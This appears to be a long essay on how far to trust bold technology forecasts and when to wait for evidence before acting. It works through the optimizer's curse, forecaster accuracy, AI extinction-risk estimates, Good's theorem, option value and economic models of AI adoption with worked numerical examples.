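Decision-makers such as ministers and foundations usually look over many possible threats and technologies and attend to whichever seems most important. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this kind of selection leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

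The optimizer's curse shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's simulated figures to fix an error, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing the options. If all the estimates are equally rough and share the same prior, this lowers every figure but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some estimates are rougher than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50 coins. The other nine have very unreliable labels ranging from 36 to 60, but each actually holds 45. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than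 the reliably labeled box holds.

A planner who compares a well-studied danger with an untested forecast of a much larger one is in a similar position. The larger danger may be real, but the planner should ask how many forecasts it was picked from and how much rougher it is than the others. Other commenters objected that the adjustment only moves the problem to the choice of prior. That is true, but someone who skips the adjustment has also chosen a prior, one in which enormous values are as common as ordinary ones.

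### People who called the unlikely event

Forecasters who make bold claims about technology often point to an earlier bold claim that came true. This would be good evidence if accurate forecasters were the most likely to predict extreme events. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts to argue that less accurate forecasters may be more likely to predict them.

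In the model explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so have more chances to be right about one.

The numbers from the shrinkage example show how this can happen. Suppose two people receive the same raw estimates, and count any true value above 2 as extreme. Rita reports the raw estimates, while Colin first shrinks each one to a fifth of its size. Rita will forecast an extreme value in about 57% of the cases where one occurs, and Colin will hardly ever do so. But only about 7% of Rita's extreme forecasts come true, and her average squared error is 4, compared with 0.8 for Colin. Forecasting 0 every time would give an average squared error of 1, so Rita does worse than someone with no information.

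In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) said that people whose wild bets paid off in the laboratory were on average the worst predictors. He said that personality seemed to explain who made such predictions in the laboratory.

The professional forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reports that Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, also had the worst record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

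Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting higher inflation than his colleagues. A visit to a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans had persuaded him that people had money to spend. He had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings.

Daily Speculations, an investment blog, asks why the study used only three years of data. It also objects that the measure builds in part of the result, because an economist whose predictions are often far from the average will score more extreme hits and also have larger errors. Some correlation between the two is therefore expected (it was 0.53). This is a fair criticism of the data as an independent test, but it weakens the main argument less, which is that extreme hits come from making extreme predictions often.

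Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. The study does not fully support this. Someone who made only two extreme forecasts in a career and got both right has a very different record from someone who got two right out of forty, and telling them apart requires the full list of their forecasts.

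Few people check all of a forecaster's predictions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that the press tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster. The paper simulates an ideal forecaster, who knows everything that could be known in advance, and an extremist, who knows the same but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist does better, with an average miss of 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe have good reason to exaggerate its probability. The fix is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, and to count how often a disaster followed when one was forecast.

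### From interest rates to technology

None of the economists in the survey was forecasting a technology. Fang warns against following someone who happened to foresee a successful disruptive technology, and Warwick Business School reports that Denrell applies the finding to entrepreneurs. Both extend the argument without new data.

The mechanism should also apply to technology forecasts, since it needs only rare extreme outcomes and weak signals, and technology has both. But the discount may need to be smaller. The average forecast of next year's interest rate is usually a decent guide, so an economist who departs from it has probably made a mistake. The prevailing view of a new technology may have no track record, so there is less reason to pull a forecast towards it.

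Someone who asks to be believed because they foresaw the last surprise is relying on the kind of evidence that Denrell and Fang found to be weak. If that person publishes data and an argument, readers can check them regardless of the person's past record.

Average error also doesn't account for what is at stake. Denrell thinks that people who doubted Elvis and the Beatles were probably sensible, given what they knew, but a record company that always reasoned this way would have missed both. A poor forecaster's warnings can still be useful to someone who knows how often they come true. Only 7% of Rita's do, but that is three times the base rate of 2.3%. It is just below the 8.3% threshold in the earlier example, so a client who paid 5 to prepare after each of her warnings would lose slightly on average. If preparing cost 4, the threshold would be 6.7% and the same client would gain.

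### Whether extinction forecasts have any basis

We know how large the discount should be with Rita, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody knows how large it should be for forecasts of human extinction from AI. They think governments should disregard the numbers. They accept such forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, but hold governments to a higher standard because governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the public. They see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and think all three fail in this case.

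An inductive estimate relies on past cases, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that AI extinction differs from other cases only in degree. For example, Davidson's inductive estimate, based on how long people have researched AI, may be some guide to when AGI will arrive, but it does not cover what happens after that.

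A deductive estimate is based on a model of how the event would happen. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. For AI, some forecasters assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far less reliable, and it doesn't address whether such a system could be controlled.

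Forecasters are left with subjective judgement, and their answers vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with proven records on mostly short-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

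The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes surveys in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI when they answered in percentages. When the researchers first mentioned some very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. The surveys show how easily someone can produce a number that means almost nothing, but the respondents had no special knowledge, so the results are little evidence about experts' judgement.

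Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record is not enough to support a number the forecaster cannot explain, because the record could hide large overestimates of small risks. Two forecasters face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, and so would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. It would take about 10⁸ forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead under the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about 10¹².

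If the floor is ε, here 0.01, the two forecasters differ only on a share ε of events. On those events, the expected difference in score is roughly ε for the logarithmic score and ε² for the Brier score, so over all events it is roughly ε² and ε³ respectively. The scores also vary a good deal by chance, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to detect the difference grows with one over its square, which gives 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

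These figures apply when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the noise cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Looking only at the events to which the second forecaster gave a 1% chance is quicker still. About a thousand of these forecasts would show that such events happen half as often as stated. So an exaggerated floor can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although a forecaster's overall score will almost never reveal it. Their objection about reference classes is harder to answer. A thousand accurate forecasts of rare floods and bank failures would not show that someone could judge the risk of extinction from AI.

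Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment. Scoring rules may also contribute, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster will rationally report the higher end of their range, but add in a note that, strictly, the best report is the mean. The mean can look high without being inflated. For example, someone who considers 1% and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5%, which is also the correct figure for an expected-value calculation.

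### Doubt in both directions

Forecasters who defend such estimates reply that critics also forecast unprecedented events, but in vaguer words, when they call a risk "negligible" or predict that restricting AI development would increase it. Numbers let people find out what they disagree about. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and both say how much a major AI-enabled cyberattack would change their estimate, an observer can later see whose expectations were closer. Numbers can also be useful on questions with no obvious precedent. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the probability of an invasion on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on why it would not happen.

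The reply is persuasive about communication but weaker as a defence of extinction estimates, because the Ukraine question concerned the next few months and forecasters already had good records on geopolitical events of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, and accept that success there is evidence that someone will forecast later milestones well. The two sides disagree about whether it is also evidence that someone can forecast extinction well. It is probably weak evidence, since a person who keeps misjudging how fast AI improves is poorly placed to judge where it leads.

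Unreliable estimates may also be too low. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident, if nobody can estimate the risk, that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but there is a gap in their argument, because showing that a 10% estimate has no good basis does not show that the risk is 0.01%.

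How people respond to this gap tends to depend on where they place the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, places it on those who dismiss a danger, because the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares criminal courts, where freeing the guilty is considered better than convicting the innocent, with emergency rooms, where investigating many false alarms is considered better than missing a real heart attack. He adds that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

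Both rules concern the threshold for action, not how likely the disaster is. Price's engineers had also designed the part that failed, as he points out, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a machine that does not yet exist.

### When a discount changes the decision

The best-known formula for doubting an argument was designed for reassuring ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

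P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious mistakes in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every thousand papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one step was wrong. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the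 Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of one of the particles.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take the report at face value, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

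For very high estimates, the same formula lowers the probability. Suppose that a model gives a 90% chance that a technology will arrive, that the model has a 30% chance of being sound, and that the probability is 10% if it is not. Then

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

The result is 34%. Thinking the model is probably wrong cuts its figure by more than half, but whether that should change what someone does depends on what preparing costs. In the earlier example, preparing saves 60 if the technology arrives.

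| Cost of preparing | Action threshold | Forecast at face value (90%) | Discounted forecast (34%) | Model ignored (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 15 | 25% | Prepare | Prepare | Do not prepare |
| 30 | 50% | Prepare | Do not prepare | Do not prepare |

When preparing costs 5, the discount doesn't change the decision. At a cost of 15, the decision depends on whether the model gets any weight at all, but not on whether it is probably right. The discount itself reverses the decision only at a cost of 30. Discounting therefore weakens the case for large, costly responses far more than the case for cheap ones.

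The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the outcome if the argument fails, as Ord and colleagues say of their own examples. It should be whatever probability we would give the outcome without the argument, so estimating it again requires a base rate and the difficult choice of a reference class. People often treat it as zero, but a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. In this example, lowering the figure from 10% to 1% would reduce the total only from 34% to about 28%. To get below the 8.3% threshold, a sceptic who accepted the 1% would have to give the model less than about an 8% chance of being sound. The boldness of the model's conclusion is some reason to doubt the model, but the sceptic would probably have to find a flaw in it to justify a figure that low.

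## The case for waiting for evidence

Someone who cannot tell how far to discount a bold forecast may not have to decide yet. If better evidence is coming and preparation will still work when it arrives, they can wait and prepare only if the technology turns out to be real. They can accept that the forecast has, say, a 20% chance of being right and that preparing now beats never preparing, and still favour waiting, because preparing now also has to beat deciding next year. Whether it does depends on how good the evidence will be and how much they lose while they wait.

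### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on all their evidence rather than on only part of it, such as who the jockey is. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered ten years later. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Ramsey, Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already found versions of the answer, Hosiasson in 1931.

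Good proved that when an observation can be made without any loss, making it before choosing has at least as high an expected value as choosing straight away. The expected value is higher unless the same act would be best whatever the observation showed.

The proof is short. Suppose that the observation has several possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, and write V(A | Eₖ) for the expected value of act A once someone knows that the result is Eₖ. A person who chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, so the most they can expect is

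max over A of Σₖ P(Eₖ) V(A | Eₖ)

A person who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over A of V(A | Eₖ)]

Looking at evidence before making a choice cannot lower the choice's expected value, because the person who looks is free to do the same thing whatever they see. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe this as comparing an average of maximums with a maximum average. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a marble comes from an urn of ten black marbles or an urn of ten white ones, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet is worth 1 on average to someone who doesn't know which urn it is. Someone who will find out first can bet only if it is the black urn, so they expect 1.5 on average, even though they may end up with nothing.

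A free test is worth having even if it cannot settle the matter, provided the person knows how unreliable it is. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* extends the theorem to cases where the evidence is itself uncertain.

### Where the theorem fails

Good assumed that the observation costs nothing, that every act is still available afterwards and works as well as before, and that the person maximises expected utility and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observation must also not change how valuable the acts are. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a free summary, but the summary names the villain and so spoils the novel.

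The theorem can also fail when other people respond to the choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected utility in games, where a person's actions may change how likely each state of the world is. Something like this could happen with regulation, since a company has less reason to look for evidence of danger if it knows that a regulator will do nothing until there is some.

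Some people reject expected utility itself. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a lottery with 100 tickets to show that such a person may prefer not to have evidence. One option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. In one version of the theory, the person squares the probability of each improvement on the worst result, so they value the second option at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about $990, and prefer the safe $1,000. If they learned that their ticket was one of the first eleven, however, they would switch to the second option. On any other ticket, both options pay the same. Finding out whether their ticket is one of the first eleven therefore amounts to taking the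 second option, which they now think is worse, so they would rather not know. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead, which the chance that it will help does not always outweigh.

A similar problem affects people who do not hold exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele change their example so that the two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them, in unknown proportions. Before anyone knows which urn the coin toss has picked, the chance of black is exactly 50% and the bet is worth 1. Once people learn it is the first urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A person who judges each option by its lowest expected value will then refuse the bet. Since they can foresee this, they would pay almost 1 to avoid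 finding out which urn it is. Bradley and Steele consider such a payment irrational, and prefer a more permissive rule that sometimes allows it but never requires it.

That result matters for technology forecasts because many people think nobody can justify an exact probability for them. Anyone who takes this view can't simply cite Good's theorem as a reason to wait. Most decisions about technology also depart from the theorem's assumptions because waiting for evidence takes time.

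### What waiting costs

In the running example, preparing now costs 5 and averts 60, which at a probability of 20% is an expected gain of 7.

Suppose the decision-maker instead waits for a signal that shows for certain whether the technology is coming, and prepares only if it is. Because of the delay, preparation averts only 50. The gain is 50 − 5 = 45 if the technology arrives and zero if it doesn't, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 45 = 9, and waiting is better than acting now. If late preparation averts only 30, the expected gain is 0.2 × 25 = 5, and acting now is better. The two are equal when late preparation averts 40.

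A perfect signal is a lot to hope for. Suppose that the signal gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the technology is coming, and a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. Someone who waits for it will prepare correctly with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% and needlessly with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If late preparation averts 50, the expected gain is

0.16 × 50 − 0.24 × 5 = 6.8

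This is slightly less than the 7 from acting now, so waiting is no longer the better choice when the signal is imperfect. The table gives the expected gain from waiting in each case.

| Late preparation averts | Perfect signal | Imperfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (delay does no harm) | 11 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

The top row illustrates Good's theorem. When delay does no harm, waiting for either signal yields more than the 7 from acting now. Waiting for the perfect signal yields 4 more, which is that signal's value of information. The gain comes from saving the 5 spent on preparation in the 80% of cases where the technology never comes.

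Being able to wait also raises the probability above which someone should act now. Without that option, the threshold was 8.3%. If a perfect signal is coming and late preparation averts 50, the threshold rises to a third. With the imperfect signal, it is about 19%. So a person can agree that a risk is well worth preparing for and still reasonably decline to prepare for it this year.

But waiting helps only if evidence arrives that could change the decision. If no signal comes and the decision-maker prepares a year late anyway, the expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5, which is 2 less than from acting at once. Even if a signal does come, it may not affect the choice. If the probability is 60% before the imperfect test, a negative result would still leave a 25% chance that the technology was coming. Someone whose preparations would still avert 50 should prepare at any probability above 10%, so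 they would prepare whatever the result. It is therefore fair to ask people who want more evidence before acting on a forecast what evidence they expect, when they expect it, and which result would change their minds.

The calculation also needs figures for how reliable the signal is. The figures for a medical test come from patients whose condition doctors later confirmed, but those for a sign that a new technology is about to arrive may be as untested as the forecast.

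### Option value

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea to explain what ordinary cost-benefit analysis missed about wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published another the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes the simplest case. Someone can develop a piece of land now or later, but cannot undo the development. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in the second period, either developed or wild, but everyone will know when that period begins. The usual analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and picks the larger. This undervalues leaving the land wild, because a person who does so can choose the better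 use after learning what each is worth. If D and W are the second-period benefits of developed and wild land, the usual analysis leaves out

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where E means the expected value. This is the option value. It is never negative, for the same reason that Good's theorem holds: an average of maximums is at least as large as a maximum of averages. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of an activity that does irreversible damage.

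Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business investment, and Fisher shows that their option value is formally identical. *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on energy finance, gives a numerical example. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 600 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of 773. A firm that compared building now only with never building would build now, and its expected profit would be 173 lower than if it had waited. The firm that waits gives up a year's sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that cannot repay its cost.

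The OECD points out that delaying an irreversible decision under uncertainty has option value only if there is also an opportunity to learn. If the widget price were going to stay unknown for fifty years, the firm would gain nothing by waiting one year.

### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

The factory and wild land examples seem to support opposite attitudes to new technology. A government has a reason to wait before spending billions to prepare for a technology, because it can't get the money back if the technology never comes. But if the technology does come and causes lasting damage, the government can't undo that either, so it also has a reason to act before the technology spreads. People who invoke option value in public arguments often mention only one of these reasons.

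Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example in which the cost of a policy can't be recovered and the pollution it would prevent is slow to disappear. The policy costs $2 billion and would end one kind of pollution. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years that will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion, so it would pass a standard analysis. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm is $30 is worth $87 million more. This assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears from the environment each year. If only 1% does, the harm lasts longer, and adopting the policy now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

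A fairly small change in how long the damage lasts therefore reverses the decision. Greater uncertainty can also favour waiting, so it is not always a reason for precaution. If the harm will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, its average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million at the original 2%, because a government that acts now and then learns that the pollutant was harmless will regret spending the whole $2 billion. A government that waits will still act in the bad case, so making that case worse while keeping the average the same does not favour acting early. This result assumes that acting after ten years still works.

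Economists have studied this balance most closely for climate change. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, reviewed earlier studies and found that those which left out catastrophes tended to favour moving slowly, because the cost of equipment for cutting emissions mattered more than the lasting effect of a few more years of emissions. Studies that included catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter cuts, but only if the probability of catastrophe rose strongly with the amount of greenhouse gas. One of them found that if a catastrophe was equally likely whatever people did, that was a reason to pollute more, since restraint would not delay it. Pindyck added that these studies mostly assumed their catastrophes rather than inferring them from data. He knew of no rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of irreversibility.

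A forecast that a technology is very likely to cause a disaster is a reason to act before there is evidence only if acting early would make the disaster less likely or less severe than acting late would.

### Slow adoption as a way of waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, waiting means continuing to use an old technology while society learns whether a new one is dangerous. The new technology makes output grow faster and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may also lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the technology, in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of these sectors would be unable to switch back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper (2023) gives the example of language models in secondary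 schools, which may be impossible to remove even after everyone can see that pupils are learning less.

A planner decides when each sector should switch. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should switch a sector when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ. The new technology is of the disastrous kind with probability μ, and if it is, a disaster arrives at a yearly rate of λ. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and the yearly damage is δ times the new technology's output.

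The left side is the sector's annual gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss. A disaster arrives at the rate μλ, and with probability η the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the present value of the loss from being stuck, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the continuing damage, minus what the new technology still produces. By assumption, this damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, so the planner abandons the technology after a disaster whenever possible.

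The planner becomes more willing to switch as time passes without a disaster. The belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

After t quiet years, the odds of disaster are their starting value times e^(−λt). Suppose the probability of disaster starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and λ is 0.1 a year, so that a disaster, if one is coming, takes ten years on average. After ten quiet years the odds are 0.25 × e^(−1), or about 0.092, which is a probability of 8.4%.

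How much the planner learns from years without a disaster depends on how soon the disaster was likely to come. With the rate of 0.05 that Acemoglu and Lensman use, the probability falls only to 13.2% after ten years, and with a rate of 0.01 it falls to 18.4%. A decade without a disaster is therefore good evidence against a danger that would probably have caused one within a few years, but poor evidence against one that would take a century. It is also poor evidence against a danger that appears only once the technology is much more powerful, which the constant rate λ does not allow for.

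### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

One might expect a better technology to be worth adopting sooner. In this model the opposite is often true. Take a sector where the new technology already produces twice as much as the old one, so that O is 1 and N is 2, and the damage is twice the output. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative values are a disaster probability of 20%, a λ of 0.05, an η of one half, a discount rate of 4% and an old growth rate of 2%. The sector gains 1 a year by switching. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, the expected loss is

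0.005 × (1/0.02 + 2/0.014) = 0.96

and the planner should switch, though only just. If it grows at 3.8%, the expected loss is

0.005 × (1/0.02 + 2/0.002) = 5.25

and the planner should wait.

The damage grows with the technology, so if a sector is stuck with a fast-growing technology, the damage hardly shrinks in today's money, however far ahead the planner looks. Faster growth also reduces the loss from waiting, because more of the technology's total benefit lies in the distant future and the planner can still collect it after a short delay. A faster-growing technology also overtakes the old one sooner, which increases the loss from waiting, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that this effect can dominate only early on.

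With these values, and damages that range from one to five times output across sectors, the best plan reaches full adoption in about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. In both cases adoption starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Unregulated firms would adopt the technology faster, because each bears only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, starting where their own losses are small and the harm to everyone else is large. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that damages democracy. A tax on using the technology would correct this if the government could set a different rate for each sector. Where it can't, Acemoglu and Lensman find that barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without damage could work better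 than leaving firms alone.

The model is a clear account of how waiting can be rational for someone who is quite optimistic, since the planner starts with an 80% chance that there will be no disaster. The timetable of 40 to 60 years deserves much less trust, because it itself depends on unvalidated forecasts. The 20% chance of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the growth rates are based on a consultancy's forecast. The result about growth also requires large damages. If the technology were still worth using in some sectors after a disaster, faster growth could justify faster adoption there. The mathematics works only when the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, here 4% a year, which excludes the explosive growth of 30% or more that some forecasters of transformative AI have in mind.

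Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns equally fast no matter how many sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans replies that people learn about a technology's harms by using it, in which case adopting it more slowly would also delay the evidence.

### When the evidence comes too late

The argument so far holds only if late action still does some good. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that it may not in complex systems, which have many interacting parts and in which a small failure can spread widely. By the time anyone understands an AI system's capabilities and effects well, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and achieves little once they know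 much more, because the disease has already spread.

The case for intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence for the danger grows. In the running example, if late preparation averts a loss of only 4, it isn't worth its cost of 5 even if the decision-maker is certain that the technology has arrived. A decision-maker who insists on conclusive evidence could then be wrong to wait at the first stage, even though not acting is the right choice at every later stage.

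Waiting is especially risky when harm grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a thirty-day delay multiplies them by about a thousand, and a policy that would have cost little in the first week may be unaffordable in the fifth. Warning signs can also appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to be too hard for AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25%. A regulator who had planned to act when scores began to rise would have had little time between the first sign and a large change.

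A jump in test scores is not itself a spreading harm, however, and Kolt and colleagues do not estimate how quickly action on AI loses its effect. Epidemiologists can measure how fast a disease spreads and work out how much harm a week's delay will do. For AI, the effect of delay probably differs from one harm to another. A government can still regulate the use of AI in hiring after several years of complaints, because employers can change their software. Evidence that arrived after a faulty system had brought down the power grid would be much less useful. Even then, the objection supports acting early only where early action would work. The pandemic comparison depends on that condition, which was met because officials knew from earlier epidemics that keeping people apart slows infection.

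## The case for acting in order to learn

Some evidence exists only because somebody acted first. For example, nobody learns how pupils respond to an AI tutor until some pupils have used one. People who wait for evidence usually assume instead that it will arrive while they wait, as the signal did in the running example.

If no signal will arrive by itself, the decision-maker may have to pay for one. If late preparation averts 50, waiting for the perfect signal is worth 2 more than preparing at once, so an experiment that produced that signal would be worth up to 2. An experiment that produced the imperfect signal would not be worth running even if it were free, because preparing at once is better than waiting for that signal. People who favour acting in order to learn want to start early, with the steps from which they can learn the most for the least money or harm.

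### Learning from adoption

Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans (2024) assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that harms can be discovered only by using the technology.

His model has two periods. Using the technology everywhere brings a benefit of b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of d per period, where d is larger than b. A planner chooses the share x of possible users who get it in the first period. If it is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of that period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely and full use makes it certain. The planner values a gain in the second period at δ times the same gain in the first.

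Suppose that the planner can withdraw the technology. Full adoption yields b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the technology if it has proved harmless, which happens with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise withdraws it and gets nothing. The expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when (1 + δ)b is greater than μ(d + δb), so adoption pays when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

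The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff gives a plus sign.

If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. A planner who could not learn would adopt only if μ were below b/d, or 25%. At a 30% probability of harm, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the second, when use continues only if the technology is safe. It can therefore be rational to adopt a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first.

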